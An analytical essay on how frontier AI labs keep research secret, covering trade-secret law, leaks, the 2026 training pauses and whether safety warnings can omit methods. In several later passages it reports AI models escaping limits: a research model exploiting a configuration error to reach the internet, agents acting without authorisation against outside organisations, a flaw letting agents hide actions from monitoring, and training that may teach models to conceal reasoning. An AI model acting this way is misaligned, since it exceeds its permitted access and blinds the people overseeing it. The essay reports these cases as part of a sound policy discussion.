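A company can easily forbid staff to share code, but a rule against hints is much harder to write. If a researcher says that she finds reinforcement learning more exciting than new architectures, she may be giving a personal opinion, repeating something from a published paper or revealing the result of a secret experiment. Her words would be the same each time, and a rule broad enough to cover all three cases would also stop her from discussing her field. xAI's reported objection to the words "Grok 3" shows how far a broad rule can reach. When a company treats public facts as confidential, staff get little help in judging which facts really are.

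Leaks are also hard to prove, because a rival that adopts the same method may have heard about it, read about it or thought of it independently. Outsiders still can't date DeepSeek's first success with plain RL, even though the company published a long report on its work. A lab that suspected a leak at a party would have to prove both what somebody said there and that the rival acted on it.

Trade-secret law mainly protects information that a company can identify specifically. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal statute, information qualifies only if it is valuable because competitors don't generally know it, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. California's law is similar, and a company suing under it must identify the secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand evidence from the other side. A precise rule for rewarding a model's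 notes, with a cap of 2,000 tokens, might pass that test, but "use more RL" probably would not.

Trade secret law protects only information that a company takes reasonable measures to keep secret, so a lab's own habits affect its legal position. Access logs and "tents", which limit project information to approved staff, support a claim, while letting anyone with code access read about most projects weakens it. The law also allows competitors to work out a method independently or by studying a product on sale, so the broad idea behind a model often loses protection soon after release. A lawsuit could even help competitors, because a court can seal the documents, but other labs would still learn from the case that the method was worth fighting over.

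A lab in San Francisco also cannot easily stop a researcher from taking what she knows to a competitor. California law voids nearly all contracts that bar employees from working for a rival. The state's courts have also rejected the argument that an employer may block a move because the employee would inevitably use its secrets in the new job. The researcher still may not disclose those secrets, but her old employer cannot monitor her conversations with her new team. The law differs for Google DeepMind's staff in London, where courts will enforce a non-compete clause if they find it reasonable.

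Dismissal is a weaker threat to people who can get another job immediately. OpenAI hired Zoph on the day he lost his post, and he left again five months later (Field 2026, *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*). Aschenbrenner says he turned down close to a million dollars in equity because accepting it meant signing an agreement not to speak. By October 2025 he was running an investment fund of more than $1.5 billion. The threat probably works better on most employees, who have fewer options, but the people who know the most valuable secrets are also the ones rivals most want to hire.

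Labs want their researchers to be visible, because good candidates like to join people whose work they know. Ghori was recruiting for his team in the same weeks as his podcast appearance. Even if a lab let only trained speakers represent it, junior staff would still meet friends from other companies after work. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the AI world consists of "the same few people at the parties" running the models at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. His former roommate Sholto Douglas now leads work on scaling RL at Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the two traded secrets, and no employer could reasonably forbid such a friendship.

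Legal protection for whistleblowers also limits how hard a company can look for leaks. Federal law protects somebody who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. *Anonymous Sources*, a database kept by AIWI, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, records that legal scholars raised questions under California labour law about OpenAI's leak-hunting tool. Of the 30 anonymous disclosures the group selected between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 concerned AI safety, but the group looks for such cases, so the count doesn't show what leaks are usually about. A tool that searches for the source of a press story can't distinguish a person exposing misconduct from one passing on a training method.

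### Do trading firms show that it can be done?

Aschenbrenner thinks the labs could keep their secrets much better, and in *Situational Awareness* he suggests that they start by adopting the practices of secretive hedge funds. He points to quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could tell in an hour.

His conversations with people at these firms show how easily a secret could get out, but not how often one has. A firm that lost a strategy would have little reason to announce it, and a rival that gained one would have none, so successes at keeping secrets are more visible than failures. Jane Street, the firm he names, sued two former traders in 2024, accusing them of taking a valuable strategy to a competitor. They denied it, and the parties settled.

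Trading firms also have tools that Californian labs lack. Many operate in New York or Chicago, where courts will enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, and they commonly pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months. A trading strategy may be worth little by the time those staff can use it elsewhere. The same delay would be even more effective in AI, where a follower may be only a few months behind, but labs in San Francisco cannot impose it.

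A trader also has a personal reason to keep quiet, because his bonus may depend on the strategy. An AI researcher with shares in her employer has a similar but much weaker reason, because a single hint about RL is unlikely to change the value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. She may gain more from the goodwill of the person she tells.

The two industries also differ in what outsiders can see. A trading firm doesn't sell its strategy, publish its results or ask its staff to give talks about it, so a competitor may not know there is anything to ask about. A lab has to release its model to make money from it, which shows competitors what is possible and gives people who meet its researchers socially a reason to ask how the model works.

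The trading firms show that people can keep a secret that takes only a few minutes to tell, which counts against the view that talk is unstoppable. Labs can use some of the firms' methods, including small groups, monitoring of files and pay spread over several years. OpenAI appears to have adopted the first two since Aschenbrenner wrote. But much of the firms' success probably comes from their incentives, which labs would not gain by improving security.

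### Which disclosures a lab can police

The table gives rough judgements, based on the cases and obstacles above, for each of the five levels of content.

| Level of content | Preventing it | Proving it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| That something works | Possible for a while, if few people know before release | Very hard, since outsiders could have guessed |
| Which direction works | Possible in prepared interviews, hardly at all in private | Very hard, since it sounds like an opinion |
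| What failed | Fairly easy in public; private talk is harder to control | Very hard, since a rival that skips an experiment leaves no trace |
| At what scale | Difficult, since suppliers and many staff know the figures | Possible if the figure is exact and few people knew it |
| Implementation detail | Easiest, since few people need it and it is hard to say aloud | Easiest, especially if somebody copied a file |

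Parameter counts, chip numbers and other figures about scale are definite enough for a company to list as secrets in a contract, yet they keep getting out. Nvidia gave the size of GPT-4 in its keynote, and American visitors told a Chinese lab how many GPUs OpenAI had per researcher. Such figures are easy to remember, impressive to repeat and useful to suppliers, and the people repeating them often have no duty of confidentiality to OpenAI.

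The research direction is the hardest level of detail to keep secret, and in the worked example of the twelve directions, knowing it was enough to save a follower months. A lab's best protection is to limit how many people know it until the model comes out. If labs now release finished models as quickly as Shlegeris thinks, that limit may have to last only a few months after the training run. But it would also have to cover the research before the run, when the team most needs to talk to colleagues about what to try next.

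## What would be gained and lost if researchers stopped talking?

If labs could stop their researchers from talking, the main benefit would be longer leads over rivals. A developer that pauses to test a model or improve its security gives those rivals time to catch up, so a longer lead would let it pause for longer without losing first place.

In the worked example of the twelve directions, a follower that had heard nothing needed 40.5 weeks, a little over nine months, to find the right method, build it and train a model. With a reliable hint it needed 27 weeks, or about six months. Suppose the follower starts on the day the leading lab finishes its own model. The leader can then pause for about nine months before the follower catches up if nobody talks, but for at most about six if the follower gets the hint. If the leader wants to restart with a two-month lead, it can pause for about seven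 months without the hint and four with it.

A remark does more damage if it gets out early. If the follower hears the hint two months before the leader finishes, and believes it, the follower catches up after only four months. A pause increases this risk because it gives staff who know an unreleased method more time to mention it.

Hints also matter more when leads are short. If a lab is four months ahead and a hint saves its rival three months, the lead shrinks to one month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Those leads already reflect what followers learn from talk, so they would probably be longer if researchers stopped talking, but nobody knows by how much.

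### The pauses of 2026

Labs have recently begun to give up some of their lead to be more cautious. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

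OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that no incident prompted the decision and that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. The delay was still in effect in early December.

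Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A lab with a four-month lead can delay that long and stay ahead, but a lab with a one-month lead would fall behind. If American labs really are only a few months apart, the time a rival saves by using hints could determine whether a lab thinks it can stop at all.

### Why each lab would rather not go first

Aschenbrenner thinks all American labs should accept the inconvenience of tighter security. He concedes that a lab whose security slowed its research by 10 per cent might suffer in competition. But he thinks the country is better off with labs that work at 90 per cent of full speed and keep their results than with labs that work at full speed and lose everything at once. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which each party's sensible choice leaves them all worse off. Over a year, a 10 per cent slowdown sets a lab back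 about five weeks, nearly as long as Anthropic's delay.

One lab's silence achieves little if several labs know the same secret. Suppose three labs do, and each has a 50 per cent chance of letting it slip to a foreign rival within a year, independently of the others. The rival then has an 87.5 per cent chance of hearing it from at least one of them. If one lab cuts its own chance to 10 per cent, the rival's chance falls only to 77.5 per cent. If all three do, it falls to 27 per cent. Once two labs have tightened their rules, the third can cut the rival's chance from about 60 per cent to 27 by doing the same. But it gains five weeks a year on the others by staying lax.

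The example exaggerates the problem if labs mostly hold different secrets, as Shlegeris suspects they do. A lab with a secret of its own has a selfish reason to keep quiet, because doing so can protect its lead whatever the other labs do.

Aschenbrenner also treated American labs as one side in a contest with China. But an American lab's closest competitor is usually another American lab, and silence would widen the gap between them too. That gap may matter more for safety, because a rival one month behind would catch up with a paused lab long before a rival nine months behind would.

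Secrecy has one practical advantage over an agreed slowdown, which is that a lab can tighten its own rules on talking without agreeing anything with its rivals. Competitors who agree to slow down together might be guilty of collusion, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

### How a lab might spend a longer lead

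A lab whose researchers stopped talking might keep its lead for longer, but nothing would oblige it to use the extra time for safety. Silence would also protect the lead of a reckless lab, and a leak could do some good if it helped a careful lab catch up with a reckless one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a safety-minded company can pull the whole industry towards better practices, and can do so more effectively if it is ahead. But he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission, and has also made many mistakes.

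A leader can also use its lead to go faster without anyone outside noticing. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a company whose AI speeds up its own research has a strong reason to use that AI internally instead of selling it to competitors. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR has since estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, an extra three months of lead contains as much progress as six months did a year ago. That makes secrecy, and the head start it gives a leader that chooses to race, more valuable.

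Anthropic's conduct gives some evidence on both sides. The company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later estimated that it had probably lost "a significant chunk" of its lead of several months as a result. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that during the current delay, dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. But smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, notes that Anthropic released one new model ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more in November. Most of what outsiders know about how Anthropic is using the delay comes from Anthropic.

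Amodei believes extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so safety researchers had little to study. He thinks another year or two spent getting models to behave as intended, before they reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The three months in the worked example would be a small part of that time, unless the benefits of secrecy build up over several generations of models, as Aschenbrenner expects.

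### What outsiders would stop hearing

Outside safety researchers also rely on informal talk. Shlegeris says he would most like to know how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how managers react to evidence that a model is not behaving as they intended. He would also like to know which people he can trust. Much of this is not secret, but outsiders find it hard to judge. He hears some of it from staff who tell him only what their employers would approve of.

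A rule against all informal talk would probably first silence the researchers who already respect their employers' wishes. People who leak methods are already breaking the rules and might continue. A badly designed crackdown could therefore deprive outsiders of their most useful information while rivals still received some of theirs.

Journalists and lawmakers learn from insiders too. The database of AIWI, a group that supports AI insiders, has 16 detailed accounts of anonymous disclosures, most of which reached the public mainly through the press. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. Earlier testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months of a six-month testing period. AIWI says that METR corroborated the account and that scrutiny in Congress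 followed. In August 2025, an employee gave Reuters a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to talk to children "romantically or sensually". Meta confirmed the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, so it has reason to stress such consequences. Some of its claims rest only on timing. For example, it notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after a newspaper story about the company. The Meta case is stronger because the company changed the document the employee had exposed.

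Outsiders would need this information most when AI progress is very fast, which is when Shlegeris thinks "gossip might dry up" anyway. A lab that felt sure of its lead would also have less reason to release its models. At that pace, being two months behind could make much of an outside researcher's work irrelevant, and the public might get its say only after a company had made irreversible decisions. Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that policymakers were already "flying blind" about the models inside companies.

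Informal talk also gives outsiders one of their few ways of checking a pause. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and was moving on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the company was using the announcement as cover for racing ahead.

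Tech Trenches makes the sceptic's case in more detail. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day training starts. The newsletter still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. A company that wasn't selling shares would have no such document, so outsiders would depend on staff who were willing to speak. If researchers stopped talking, outsiders would lose that check on the pauses that silence is supposed to make possible.

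### What silence costs inside a lab

Secrecy also slows the labs that practice it. Delaney and Acharya think that measures such as isolated computer networks could delay development and deter talented recruits who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture. People who want AI to develop more slowly may see some of this delay as a benefit if it affects every lab.

But secrecy rules that slow capability research also slow safety work. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee's access closes more than half the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the company's chief executive. The rest is hidden even from most staff, and safety researchers can't check a project for danger if they aren't cleared for it. A lab could give its safety staff wider access than other employees, but more people would then know each secret.

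Strict rules can also frighten people who want to report something dangerous, and they run a greater risk than researchers who only want to swap techniques at dinner. AIWI says that many insiders stay anonymous because they fear retaliation, and that it recorded more anonymous disclosures in a single year than named whistleblowers in nearly a decade. Fear may not explain all of that increase, since journalists were also paying more attention to AI companies. Even so, if a company fires people over documents they say they had cleared of secrets, and searches staff messages for the sources of news stories, a worried employee may decide it is safest to say nothing.

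### Can a warning leave out the method?

Most people who study the subject would like labs to report risks and incidents but keep their methods private. Delaney and Acharya, for example, want the government to require more openness about companies' most capable internal models while still protecting those models from rivals. It is often possible to report problems without helping anyone build a stronger model, as in two disclosures about OpenAI. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, which it could do without explaining how it trains them. METR and Redwood, where Shlegeris works, reported in October that they had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

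None of AIWI's 16 accounts reveals how to train a model either, but AIWI was looking for misconduct and would have had little reason to include training tricks. Some disclosures are harder to sort. The table gives rough judgements on five cases, the last of which is disputed.

| Disclosure | What it warned of | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules for chatbots, 2025 | Harm to children | Nothing about training |
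| Unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Attacks on outside organisations | Little about training |
| Shorter safety tests at OpenAI, 2025 | Dangers that testers might miss | That new models could come out sooner |
| Meta's Llama 4, 2025 | Meta entering a specially tuned version in public tests | That Behemoth, the family's largest model, was not working well |
| The reported training technique behind OpenAI's Astra, 2026 | Models whose reasoning nobody can monitor | A direction that may make models more powerful |

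Meta's engineers exposed possible cheating and a failed experiment in the same story. A rule that let them report the cheating but not the failure would be workable, because the two facts are separate. Such a rule would be harder to apply to the Astra case. If a technique makes a model stronger and also hides its thinking, warning people about it also gives other developers a hint about how to make their models stronger. OpenAI's chief scientist disputed the report, but any technique of that kind would raise the same difficulty.

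Many questions about safety depend on how models are trained. Shlegeris wants to know how labs train their reasoning models because the training may distort the chain of thought. Even if a lab never rewards the chain of thought directly, training the model to write pleasing final answers could also teach it to write pleasing reasoning, and people monitoring that reasoning would then learn less from it. To find out whether this is happening, he would need to know what the lab rewards and how, which is close to implementation detail. He also lists RL on chains of thought among the few algorithmic secrets that have mattered for safety, and it was one of the most commercially valuable.

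Formal reports could replace some informal warnings. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires large frontier AI developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks from models they use internally. Officials can therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model without informal disclosure. But outside researchers do not receive these reports, and Shlegeris describes the requirement as one of the weaker forms of transparency. The law also lets companies remove trade secrets from the safety documents they must publish, so when a danger comes from the training method, a company can withhold the part that explains it.

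Companies also write these documents themselves, and Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they could easily game such reports. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and he takes this to mean that the company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". He doesn't claim that the SB 53 version is false.

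SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. An employee whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks may report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. This protects an employee whose warning contains a trade secret much better than a company's promise does. It doesn't protect an engineer on an ordinary training team who notices the danger first, or anyone who goes to a journalist or an outside researcher. Federal law protects people who reveal trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected breach of the law, but a lab that trains a model whose reasoning is hard to read may not have broken any law.

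Amodei wants every frontier company to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether the company is following its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training process as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. An evaluator who knows a method could warn the public of its dangers without revealing the method itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz writes that neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because the labs have intellectual property to hide.

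Full access would still leave the problem of how much to disclose. Suppose METR discovered that a particular way of training taught models to conceal their reasoning. It could warn the public without naming the technique, and lawmakers might not need to know more. Other labs would need to know the technique to avoid it, but a lab that learned it might decide to use it.
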